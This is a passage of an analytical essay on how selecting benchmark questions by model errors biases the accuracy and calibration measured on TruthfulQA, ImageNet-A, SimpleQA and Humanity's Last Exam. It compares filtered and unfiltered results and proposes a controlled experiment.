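GPT-3-175B, the filter model, has the largest difference, at 14 points. The difference averages about 2.5 points across the 13 other models that Lin and colleagues tested, including six not shown here. Differences of a few points could be chance, since each has a standard error of roughly 3 points, but 14 points is well beyond that. If the 2.5 points reflect how much easier the unfiltered questions are in general, the filter lowered GPT-3-175B's score by about 11 or 12 points more than it lowered the others'.

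Changing the prompt removed most of the penalty on the filtered questions. Lin and colleagues had filtered the questions with a prompt that contained a few ordinary trivia questions and answers. When they instead told GPT-3-175B to take questions literally and avoid common myths, its score rose to 59.5% on the unfiltered questions and 57.8% on the filtered ones.

However, the 380 questions are not a sample of the source pool, because their writers had just spent time learning what GPT-3 gets wrong and chose topics accordingly. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the final step, testing the questions on the model, and leaves out whatever the writers' experience added. The whole procedure could have a larger effect.

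The small penalty for other models suggests that the models made rather different mistakes. Lin and colleagues counted how many of four models, the largest from each family, answered each question truthfully. All four failed on 26.2% of the questions, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent at the same overall rates. The counts imply an average correlation of about 0.17 between two models' errors, well below the 0.38 to 0.46 that Chen measured for recent models. A similar filter based on one 2026 model's errors might therefore lower other models' scores more, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

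### Whether the filter made larger models look worse

TruthfulQA became known for the surprising result that larger models scored lower. Lin and colleagues attribute this to *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. A larger model learns that text more thoroughly, including its misconceptions. But the largest GPT-3 was also the model used to filter the questions, so the filtering could have produced the same pattern.

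The unfiltered questions separate the two explanations fairly well. On all 817 questions, GPT-3's score falls with every increase in size, from 33.0% to 20.9%. On the 380 unfiltered questions, it falls from 37.8% to 25.8%, then rises to 28.4% for the largest version. The filter therefore accounts for the last drop, but most of the decline remains without it. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used for filtering, also decline on the unfiltered questions, from 38.4% for the smallest model to 28.7% for the largest.

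Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments to rule out odd wording as the cause of the models' errors. In the first, they made *matched controls* by changing one to three words of a question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. For example, GPT-3-175B said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but it answered correctly when the question was about mops. In every model family, larger models did better on the controls. In the second experiment, they paraphrased the questions, and scores hardly changed overall. When asked how long a goldfish's memory is, GPT-3-175B said three seconds, and it gave the same answer when asked how long a goldfish remembers something.

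Both results count against odd wording as the cause, but they reveal less about the filter. The controls had not gone through it, so a model would do better on them even if selection were the only cause. And if a question survived because GPT-3 repeats a myth about goldfish, GPT-3 will also get the paraphrased question wrong. The paraphrases do show that the errors were stable. In the terms of the derivation, *t* was close to 0 for many of these questions, and little of the failure was due to chance errors that a fresh run would correct.

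The scoring is a third possible cause. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and so does a true but irrelevant remark. Small models gave many such answers. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave informative answers 72.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the largest. If only answers that are both true and informative are counted, the smallest version scores 14.2% and the largest 18.2%, so the decline disappears. But evasive answers can't be the whole explanation either, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where evasion is impossible. On that version, GPT-J 6B scored 12 points below GPT-Neo 125M. Imitation remains a good explanation for many individual errors, but the filter and the scoring also contributed to the overall trend.

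The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results for models from 2021 and 2022, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These did better than GPT-3, and among the largest models truthfulness rose with size again. These results don't show how a 2026 model would perform. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a high score would be hard to interpret.

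The original experiments also do not show whether the models were calibrated on TruthfulQA, because Lin and colleagues graded the answers without measuring the models' confidence in them. The comparison between the two groups of questions therefore covers only accuracy.

### Photographs that a classifier got wrong

Researchers did measure calibration in an image recognition experiment with a much harsher filter. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They downloaded new photographs of these categories from the web and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or assigned the correct category a confidence above 15%.

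For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs, and filtering reduced these to 8,925. Some mistakes, such as taking a Persian cat for a lynx, were very common, so a further step limited how often the same confusion could appear. This left 1,452 dragonfly photographs, from which the researchers picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

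Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs in these categories correctly. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used in the filtering, also got 2.2%. The filter's effect transferred almost completely to classifiers of the same generation, whereas TruthfulQA's filter mainly affected the model used for filtering. The photographs were also newly collected, so some of the drop in accuracy may have other causes, but the filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs and must account for a large part of it.

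Newer designs were less affected. DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that many classifiers with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet score almost zero on ImageNet-A, but that above that level, accuracy on the filtered set catches up rapidly. A test set built from the mistakes of one generation of models evidently becomes less extreme for later generations, though this does not make it representative.

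Hendrycks and colleagues plotted the root-mean-square calibration error on ImageNet-A to compare classifiers of different sizes and designs. They did not plot it for the same pool of photographs before filtering, so how filtering affected calibration is unknown even here. When accuracy is 2%, this error depends almost entirely on how confident the classifier is, as it does for the lowest-scoring models on Humanity's Last Exam.

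In their companion set, ImageNet-O, the filter acts on confidence directly. The set contains 2,000 photographs of things outside the thousand categories, for which a classifier should have low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. They then tested how well a classifier's confidence separates these from familiar photographs, on a scale where random guessing scores about 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, no better than guessing, but only because the researchers had selected photographs on which its confidence was misleading. The score therefore does not measure what share of all unfamiliar photographs would mislead it.

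### Selecting on a noisy measurement

A filter that runs a model only once is noisy, since the model might have answered differently on another run. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows how much such noise can distort a dataset, even when nobody is trying to make the dataset hard.

They examined ImageNet-v2, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019 as a replication of ImageNet's test set. To make the replication equally difficult, Recht's team matched the photographs on *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who agree that a photograph shows what its label says. Classifiers still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the replication.

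But each selection frequency came from only about ten annotators. Most of the candidate photographs were less clear than ImageNet's, so when a candidate had a high measured frequency, it was often by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. Suppose you have a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. You flip every coin ten times and "match" the piles by keeping the fair coins that came up heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass, and only flipping it again can distinguish it from a trick coin.

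When they showed each photograph to 40 new annotators, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for the copy. In the data used for matching, the copy's average had been 2 points higher. After correcting for the bias, they estimated the unexplained loss of accuracy at 3.6 ± 1.5 points, down from 11.7.

In their simplified model, adding annotators per photograph reduces the problem slowly. In the example they plot, a share *n*/(*n* + 4) of a copy matched with *n* annotators per photograph has the intended quality, and the rest is no better than the unselected candidates. That share is 71% with ten annotators and 91% with forty.

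ImageNet-v2 selected images using people's labels, not a model's mistakes, but the same statistical point applies to filtering by model errors. If a question was kept because the model answered it wrong, that answer cannot also be used as evidence of how often the model gets the question wrong. Estimating that rate requires having the model answer the question again.

### Measuring calibration before and after a filter

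None of these studies compared calibration on filtered and unfiltered questions, which is the comparison most relevant here. Phang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used both kinds of questions but did not measure the models' confidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration only after filtering. The missing comparison would be simple to run on current language models.

The experiment would start with a large pool of factual questions, drawn at random from a defined population and with carefully checked answers. A model would answer every question in at least two independent runs, stating its confidence each time. One run would be used only to filter the questions. The other would be used to measure calibration on the whole pool, the questions the filter kept, and a random sample the same size as the kept set. The random sample is needed because expected and root-mean-square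 calibration errors both tend to be higher on small sets, where chance alone moves each confidence group's accuracy away from its average confidence.

If the model is calibrated, the filter keeps about one in ten of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, so keeping 200 at that level would require about 2,000 in the pool. With 200 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the effects that the derivation predicts for plausible values of *r*.

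For the filter model, it would be useful to measure how far filtering lowers accuracy at a given confidence and how overconfident the model was on the pool before filtering. Repeating the scoring with models that had no part in the filter would show how much of the bias carries over to them at a fixed confidence, which none of the published correlations measures. With enough runs and filter models, researchers could also use the same stored answers to compare lenient filters like SimpleQA's with strict ones like that of Humanity's Last Exam.

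Filtering by model errors could raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 2% of the pool has a wrong key and the filter keeps a fifth of all questions, up to 10% of the kept questions could have one. Experimenters would need to recheck the kept questions and report results with and without the faulty ones.

Filtering a fixed pool of questions would still not reproduce the effect of people rewriting a question until a model fails. Measuring that effect requires two groups of writers with the same topics and instructions, where only one group sees the model's answers. TruthfulQA's 380 untested questions come close to such a comparison, but the same people wrote both the tested and untested questions, and they wrote the untested ones after practising on GPT-3.

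## Calibration results on SimpleQA

Of the filtered benchmarks, SimpleQA has the best data for comparing calibration on filtered and unfiltered questions. The published set doesn't include the drafts its writers discarded, but researchers have since measured the calibration of the same models on SimpleQA and on trivia sets that had no error filter.

### How OpenAI collected the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write short questions with a single answer that would not change over time. For each draft, the trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. The trainer could continue with the question only if at least one answer was incorrect, and otherwise had to write a new one. For most of the process, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4, but towards the end Wei and colleagues replaced one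 version with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. OpenAI's announcement says only that "most questions" had to draw a false answer.

This filter is mild because a question can pass even if three of the four answers are right, so the derivation gave a much smaller loss of accuracy for this rule than for one that requires four wrong answers. Once GPT-3.5 was on the panel, a question could pass even if every GPT-4 version answered it correctly.

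An answer such as "I don't know" counted as not attempted, so a question did not pass if the models only declined or answered correctly. The rule therefore selected for questions that drew false statements, not for ignorance in general. This matters for calibration because a model rarely looks overconfident when it declines to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reused SimpleQA's confidence prompt with several families of models and found that stated confidence was almost always near zero when a model said it didn't know, but consistently high when it answered wrongly.

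The rule explains only part of SimpleQA's difficulty. It allowed up to 75% of the answers that the trainers saw for the kept questions to be right, but GPT-4o scored only 38.2% on the finished set. Much of the rest probably comes from the trainers choosing obscure facts, such as the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold. The rule encouraged such choices because trainers had to start again if a draft question was too easy.

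### The 2024 scores and the comparison with Claude

Wei and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since replaced. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% |

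Wei and colleagues used the Claude models, which had no part in the filter, to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. The Claude models did not do well either, so the researchers concluded that the questions are probably challenging for the strongest models generally.

Claude's score is weak support for the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than a third of the questions and correctly answered 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with about 39% for GPT-4o. It would have matched GPT-4o's overall score if it had guessed correctly on 27% of the questions it declined. Its accuracy on those questions is unknown, and they were presumably the hardest ones for it, so the comparison doesn't show which model the set was harder for.

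A second problem is that Claude may tend to fail on the same questions as GPT-4. If it does, the filter lowered Claude's score too, and the low score doesn't show that the unfiltered drafts were hard. Checking whether they were would require testing Claude on equally obscure questions that had not been filtered.

### SimpleQA Verified

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a later revision of the benchmark, gives some evidence on shared errors because it selected for difficulty again with different models. It cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. It removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed.

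SimpleQA Verified used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select hard questions. When several questions cited the same web page, it kept one that all three models had answered wrongly, or a random one if there was none. It also favoured hard questions when removing duplicates and balancing topics. Cleaning up the answers had made the set easier, so it finally discarded another 73 questions that all three models had answered correctly.

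This last step amounts to a small experiment on how filtering affects a model that played no part in choosing which questions to discard. Haas and colleagues report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the final questions, so its F-score is practically its accuracy. Discarding 73 questions, 7% of the set, lowered that score from 58.4% to 55.6%, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered nearly all of them correctly.

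The thirteen models that Haas and colleagues tested had almost the same average score on SimpleQA Verified as on the original. Only four models had statistically significant changes. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models used for filtering, and the two Claude models are closely related to another. On TruthfulQA, filtering also lowered the score of the model used for it, with less effect on other models, but here the penalty seems to extend to later models from the same company. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, and the cleaning changed the question set in other ways.

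Newer models are much more accurate. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that is right 72% of the time can be overconfident by at most 28 points, even if it states 100% confidence on every question. For GPT-4o, the limit on the original set was about 62 points. Filtering questions by older models' errors therefore results in a lower maximum measured overconfidence for newer models.

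High scores on a public question set need some caution because models may have been trained on the questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page notes this suspicion about Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Models also differed greatly in how often they declined to answer: Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and retired the scores it had measured without this instruction. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The older scores therefore partly measure a model's willingness to guess. This willingness also affects calibration, because it determines which answers enter the calculation. Neither Epoch AI nor Haas and colleagues report calibration.

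### Stated confidence and answer frequency

Wei and colleagues measured calibration on the original set for GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller "mini" version of each. They sorted the answers by stated confidence into 15 intervals of equal width and plotted the accuracy in each. More confident answers were right more often, but all four models were much less accurate than their stated confidence implied. The gap was smaller for the larger models.

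The second test measured answer frequency over 100 runs of each question and divided the questions by that frequency into 30 equal-sized groups. Accuracy again rose with confidence in all four models, but this time o1-preview's points lay close to the diagonal.

o1-preview answered the same questions in both tests, so question selection can't fully explain why its stated confidence was too high. The answer-frequency result also shows that an error filter doesn't have to make every measure of confidence look too high. The measures probably differ because a model that doesn't know when an album was certified gold tends to give different dates in different runs, which lowers its answer frequency, but it can still state 85% confidence in each date. Answer frequency therefore already reflects much of the difficulty that the filter selected for, and in the derivation, difficulty that the confidence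 measure reflects causes no bias. The filter also biases o1-preview's results less because o1-preview wasn't one of the models used to filter the questions.

The match between o1-preview's answer frequency and its accuracy could be partly accidental. Comparing answers as strings of text understates their frequency when spellings differ, which would hide some overconfidence. The model's answer frequency may also have been below its accuracy on the draft questions, and filtering may then have lowered accuracy to that level.

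*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. It used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, so that different spellings counted as the same answer. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, were well calibrated when they answered directly, meaning that how often they gave an answer closely matched how often it was right. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models are trained. If a model's most frequent answers came up 70% of the time but were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by giving them less probability, so training tends to close the gap.

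Their explanation assumes that this holds on each test set separately. An error filter could break that assumption by collecting questions on which models' top answers are false. Good calibration on SimpleQA suggests that the filter had little effect of this kind on these base models, possibly because they shared few persistent errors with GPT-4. The result doesn't carry over to chat models. Calibration was unreliable after instruction training and when a model reasoned step by step before answering. Both conditions apply to o1-preview, so the theory doesn't predict its good result.

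### The same models on unfiltered questions

Two studies of stated confidence allow a direct comparison with unfiltered sets. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, a set derived from questions people asked when looking for information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about particular people, places and things. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for one model from each study.

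| Model | Question set | Error filter | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Chhikara) | TriviaQA | no | 89.7% | 7.1 |
| | FaVIQ | no | 56.2% | 31.5 |
| | SimpleQA | yes | 35.1% | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (Xi and colleagues) | TriviaQA | no | 72.9% | 17.8 |
| | Natural Questions | no | 44.0% | 43.6 |
| | EntityQuestions | no | 26.7% | 52.9 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | yes | 6.6% | 66.1 |

Both models have their largest error on the filtered set. But error also rises steeply among the unfiltered sets as accuracy falls, and the filtered sets continue that trend, so these results don't show that the filter caused the whole difference. Between TriviaQA and FaVIQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 33.5 points and its ECE rose by 24.4. At that rate, its ECE on SimpleQA would be about 47 points, and Chhikara measured 45. The other eight models' errors on SimpleQA are between 3 and 17 points lower than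 the same calculation predicts. For Qwen3-14B, a line through the TriviaQA and EntityQuestions results predicts an ECE of 68 points on SimpleQA Verified, and Xi and colleagues measured 66.

The models' calibration on SimpleQA is no worse than we would expect from their low accuracy there, although a straight line through two question sets is a crude standard, and the sets differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues also found that overconfidence increased with difficulty on other tests.

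The filter may still have raised the calibration error, since it may have caused some of the low accuracy. A filter that removes right answers and leaves confidence unchanged raises the ECE of an overconfident model by one point for every point of accuracy lost. Ordinary difficulty had almost the same effect between Chhikara's two unfiltered sets, where the ECE rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points for every point of accuracy lost, because the models' confidence dropped little on harder questions. These figures therefore don't show how much of the error on SimpleQA comes from the filter and how much from ordinary difficulty.

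### Whether the models could have known

Whether a model could have predicted its own errors is a better clue. If the filter had kept only questions that the model couldn't distinguish from ones it answers correctly, no other measure of its confidence should do much better than its stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues tested a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA Verified, its ECE for Qwen3-14B was 7.5 points, compared with 66.1 for the model's stated confidence. The model's accuracy was 6.6%, so the probe's average estimate was at most about 14%, while the average stated confidence was roughly 70%. The model's activations contained information that most of its answers were doubtful, but its stated confidence did not reflect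 this.

Most of Qwen3-14B's overconfidence on this set is therefore a real defect in how it reports confidence. The result may not hold for GPT-4o, because errors by models in its family influenced which questions were included. Qwen3-14B is a small model that would answer few of these questions correctly with or without the filter, and a missing fact may be easier to detect than a learned error.

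*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports another sign of a defect in GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model. For each SimpleQA question, GPT-4.1 gave its confidence in its own answer and in ten alternatives it had generated. Only one answer can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were higher on questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong than on those it got right, which means it gave higher confidence to suggested answers in general when it lacked the relevant knowledge. An error filter can put more such questions into a benchmark, but it doesn't explain why a model's total confidence is higher on them.

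Measured calibration also depends on the question format. Chhikara repeated the test as multiple choice, giving the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 35.1% to 73.4%, and its ECE fell from 45.0 to 3.7 points. Its ECE fell from 31.5 to 3.6 on FaVIQ and rose slightly on TriviaQA, from 7.1 to 8.3. In this format, GPT-4o was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as on FaVIQ, and somewhat better than on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that the trainers had filtered questions using free answers, and the false answer that got a question into SimpleQA may not have been among the options. GPT-4o-mini improved by about as much on SimpleQA but started out much worse, and it still had an ECE of 32 points with an accuracy of 47%.

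## Calibration results on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has a much stricter filter than SimpleQA, and its organisers publish a calibration error for nearly every model they test. They have also published how many attempts the filter rejected, so readers can estimate how much of the error the filter could have caused.

### How the organisers selected the questions

Before contributors could submit a question, an automatic check gave it to several models and compared their answers with the contributor's. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions, about 86% of the exam, went to these four and to o1-mini and o1-preview.

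About three quarters of the questions are exact-match, meaning that the model has to write a short answer. Every filter model had to answer these incorrectly. The rest are multiple-choice questions with at least five options. The appendix to Phan and colleagues' paper allows one model to answer these correctly, since it may have guessed, while the main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules agree for a text question with five options, where one right answer among six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They disagree for an image question, where one right answer among four models is 25%.

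Contributors had good reasons to keep trying, since the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the fifty best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. The organisers also encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper in the journal Nature, reports that about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged attempts stumped the models, and that expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. A second round of review produced the public exam and a private held-out set. After the launch, the organisers removed questions that were faulty or easy to look up, added some from a reserve, and settled on 2,500 public questions in April 2025.

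The human reviewers selected for advanced knowledge, which the automatic check did not. Their instructions included a warning that models can fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge, and the second-round scoring guide called for low scores on very basic questions that models happened to get wrong. This probably made the finished exam look harder than the 13,000 questions that passed the check. Under the guide, a question was also rated borderline if any model had answered it correctly, which tightened the error filter slightly further.

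### How the organisers measure confidence

The test prompt calls for an explanation, an answer and a "confidence score between 0% and 100%" for that answer. Another model, o3-mini, then checks the answer against the key and records the stated confidence, or 100% if none is stated. This default makes little difference for a model that usually states 90%, but it would inflate the measured calibration error of a model that usually states low confidence and often omits the figure.

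The organisers then calculate the root-mean-square calibration error with existing code. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition of the exam, gives the code's settings as squared gaps between confidence and accuracy and a parameter of 100. This parameter matches the groups of 100 predictions in *AugMix*, so the code probably sorts the 2,500 answers by confidence and divides them into about 25 equal groups. With groups of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of a few points by chance, which is small compared with the errors below.

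### The launch results

Newer models have since overtaken those that Phan and colleagues tested for the benchmark's launch in early 2025, but the launch figures are still useful because half of the tested models had also been used to filter its questions.

| Model | Filter model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84 |
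| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | no | 13.4% | 80 |

Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design". The filter models still got some questions right because their answers vary from run to run and the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed one right answer. The organisers could have run the models again and discarded those questions too, but they chose not to filter so strictly.

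GPT-4o's score shows the filter's influence particularly clearly. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so blind guessing among five options on those alone would earn 4.8% of the total marks. GPT-4o got 2.7% on the whole exam. Guessing would earn somewhat less than 4.8% because some questions have more than five options. Even so, a score this low suggests that GPT-4o repeated many of the errors that had got the questions past the filter, as RoBERTa-Large did on the questions written against it.

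The models that took no part in the filtering did only a little better than the filter models, and Grok 2 scored below three of the four filter models. The two groups may share many errors, or the questions may be too hard for any model of that generation. The scores fit both explanations. The clearest exception is o3-mini, which got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right, compared with 7.4% for o1, but did worse than o1 on humanities questions.

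DeepSeek-R1 and o1 had almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 10 points lower. Because both accuracies were so low, the lower error means that DeepSeek-R1 stated lower confidence than o1. The filter can't have directly caused this difference in confidence.

### What the rejected attempts imply

A rough calculation from the organisers' totals shows how large a calibration error the filter could produce by itself. About 81% of the attempts failed to defeat the models. Suppose a single filter model had answered those 81% correctly, and only those, and had stated 81% confidence every time. It would be perfectly calibrated on the whole pool of attempts. If it then got 3% of the exam right with the same stated confidence, its calibration error would be 78 points, not far below the 83 to 89 published for the real filter models.

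But there were several filter models, and an exact-match question failed the filter if any of them answered it correctly. Each model was therefore right on less than 81% of attempts, and how much less depends on how often the models were wrong on the same questions. The next table treats all questions as exact-match and assumes six equally accurate models. Its middle row uses the same Beta distribution as the derivation. The correlation of 0.46 is the one Chen measured among fifteen models on mixed questions.

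| Overlap between the six models' errors | Each model's accuracy on the pool | Error on the exam of a model calibrated on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | about 21 points |
| Correlation of 0.46 | 52% | about 49 points |
| Complete | 81% | about 78 points |

The middle row is the most realistic, though Chen's correlation comes from other models and questions. By that estimate, the filter could account for roughly 50 points of the launch errors, and the remaining 30 to 40 would be overconfidence the models already had on the pool. Even if the errors had coincided completely, the four filter models' calibration errors would still be about 7 to 11 points too high for their accuracy on the exam. A calibrated model whose confidence varied a lot could exceed the limit slightly, but this is unlikely to explain all four cases.

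This calculation has several weaknesses. The 70,000 attempts include revisions, so a contributor who changed a question five times before the models failed to answer it added five nearly identical rejected attempts. There were therefore fewer distinct questions than attempts, and the share of questions that eventually passed was larger than the share of attempts that passed. The accuracy of any single model on the pool is also unknown. Reviewers selected the exam from the 13,000 questions that passed, and the models' confidence may have been different on the questions the reviewers left out.

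Phan and colleagues' paper gives no confidence figures for the rejected attempts. Such figures would largely settle the matter. The organisers may have them, because the paper refers to the same prompt that asks for a confidence score when describing the automatic check, so the models may have stated their confidence on every attempt.

### Accuracy and confidence in later models

Calibration error on the exam has fallen considerably since its launch. The error can fall because a model answers more questions correctly or because it states lower confidence, and these causes can be partly distinguished using the published figures. A model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its RMS calibration error, so its mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus that error. The mean is close to this limit if the model is overconfident by about the same amount at every confidence level.

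For each of five companies, the table compares a model tested at the exam's launch with a later model, using only text questions. The launch figures come from Phan and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues measured the later models on the original exam in early 2026.

| Launch model and later model | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 2.3% → 33.4% | 88 → 45 | 90% → 78% |
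| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3% → 39.0% | 83 → 40 | 87% → 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6% → 40.4% | 87 → 56 | 92% → 96% |
| Grok 2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.2% → 19.9% | 89 → 73 | 92% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% → 24.9% | 73 → 56 | 82% → 81% |

For Google, xAI and DeepSeek, the improvement in accuracy is enough to explain the whole fall in calibration error. Gemini's error fell by 31 points while its accuracy rose by 36, so stated confidence on these questions is probably about the same for Gemini 3 Pro as it was for Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's error fell by 12 points more than its accuracy rose, and Anthropic's by 8 points more, so stated confidence probably also fell in their newer models.

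In 2025, GPT-5 had a much lower calibration error than Gemini 2.5 Pro at a similar accuracy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points for GPT-5, compared with 21.6% and 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given these figures, GPT-5's mean confidence was at most 75%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's could have been as high as 94%.

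The best accuracy on the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain with Scale AI has continued to rise, from GPT-5's 25.3% in August 2025 to 54.8% by autumn 2026. The top-scoring model then had a calibration error of 39 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests with the same questions, reports similar accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5.

The next two entries on the 2026 leaderboard of Phan and colleagues have almost identical accuracies, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. At this accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence on every question would have an error of about 54 points, so the second model must state close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. Its error is much lower than GPT-4o's 89 only because it is right more often. The first model's mean confidence is at most about 67%. Since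 both models answered the same questions with almost the same accuracy, their calibration errors differ because of the confidence they state.

The number of rejected attempts also limits how well calibrated a later model could be on the original pool, even if that model wasn't used for the filtering. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 60% of the exam. If it missed the same share of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, it would make about 7,700 errors, or 11% of all the attempts. Its accuracy on the pool would then be at most 89%, even if it answered every rejected question correctly. Its mean confidence on the exam was probably close to 96%, and it would hardly be less confident on the easier rejected questions. If the answer key is reliable, Gemini 3 Pro is therefore probably overconfident on the pool too. For GPT-5.2, accuracy on the pool would be at most about 88%, but its mean confidence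 on the exam was at most 78%, so the same argument doesn't rule out good calibration.

The lower confidence of some newer models may not reflect better self-knowledge in general. The questions have been public since early 2025, and the Nature version of the paper lists later models separately because their developers had access to the questions. A model could have learned from its training text that language models usually answer questions of this style incorrectly. Results on the private set might show whether this happened, but the leaderboard doesn't include them.

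A company's relatively low confidence on Humanity's Last Exam evidently doesn't guarantee that its models will be less overconfident on other tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies for their confidence in a question-answering test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, which is close to the largest overconfidence possible at that accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and mildly overconfident on the version in which the evidence was buried. The comparison with Humanity's Last Exam is loose because these models are newer than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the ones compared there.

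Future figures may also be hard to compare with past ones. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition of the exam that it keeps updating. The organisers corrected questions and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from their reserve. The replacements could raise a model's calibration error on the new version even if its confidence stayed the same.

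### Whether a model should allow for the filter

Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise their uncertainty on such questions. Their first paper also called confident wrong answers on the exam "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", but the corresponding passage in Nature omits the phrase. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that calibration error measures only how well a model estimates its accuracy after answering, whereas in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with low confidence.

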